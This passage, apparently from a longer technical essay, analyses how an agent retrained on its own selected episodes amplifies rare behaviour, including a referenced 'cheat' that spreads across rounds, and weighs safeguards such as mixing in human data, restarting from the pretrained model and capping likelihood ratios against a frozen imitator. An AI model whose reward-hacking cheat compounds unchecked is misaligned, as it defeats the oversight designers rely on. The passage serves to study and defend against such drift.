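Marks's simplest safeguard is to keep a fixed share of the training data human, for instance half. Whether that works depends on how selective the request is. Let s be the share of the agent's own episodes in the data, and suppose the agent always copies the top fraction q of the mixture. If the amplification factor of the very best episodes settles at a value a, then a must satisfy

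a = ((1 − s) + s × a) ÷ q

which gives a = (1 − s) ÷ (q − s). This works only if s is smaller than q. With q at 10 percent, the factor settles at 19 when 5 percent of the data are the agent's own and at 91 when 9 percent are. From 10 percent upwards, nothing stops the growth until the agent produces only the best episodes. Keeping half the data human would not even slow the cheat in Marks's example, because it would still compete with the same 499 episodes.

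Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a similar limit for models that train on the sample a user picks out of K. Their bound on drift holds only if the model's own samples make up less than 1/K of the data. Without any original data, the model ends up producing only the samples with the highest reward. In experiments on small images, they selected for a classifier's confidence, regardless of what the image showed, and some kinds of image still crowded out others. Mixing in two-thirds original data kept the kinds roughly balanced. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image generator when somebody selected the samples maliciously.

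Marks also hoped that people could give bad behaviour a low score before it became common. This depends on their standards not changing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows them. If the system trains only on what they pick, an output with a large enough early lead comes to dominate. If every round includes enough original data, the system converges to the same state wherever it starts.

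Another way to slow the shift is to start each round from the original pretrained model. Amin and colleagues do this while keeping all the demonstrations in the data, and found it useful for avoiding drift. They also report that results often improve a lot after one round, and fewer rounds leave less chance for the shift to compound.

### Counting from the original log

The designer can keep track of compounding by always measuring against the people in the first log.

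1. Keep the original log and a model that imitates it, and never retrain that model.
2. Before the first round, choose the largest cumulative factor k that is acceptable.
3. After each round, run the agent. For every action it takes, divide the probability the agent gave that action by the probability the frozen imitator gives it, and multiply these ratios over the episode.
4. If any product exceeds k, go back to the previous version of the agent.

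In a deterministic environment, the designer can estimate the factor in advance by multiplying together the 1/p of each round, where p is the share of that round's episodes that met the request. If k is 10, three rounds of keeping the top half are acceptable, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but a fourth would raise the factor to 16. Repeating a fixed request leaves the factor unchanged once the agent meets it every time. When outcomes depend partly on chance, this estimate can be far too low, as in the closed bridge example, so only the measured ratios are reliable.

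A sample of episodes can miss the rare ones with the largest ratios. The running cap that limits a single round also works over many rounds, as long as the frozen imitator stays in the denominator. The imitator's probability for an action that nobody in the original log took is little more than a guess, so a person should read any episode containing such an action before it enters the training data. In Marks's example, that person would have seen the first cheat.
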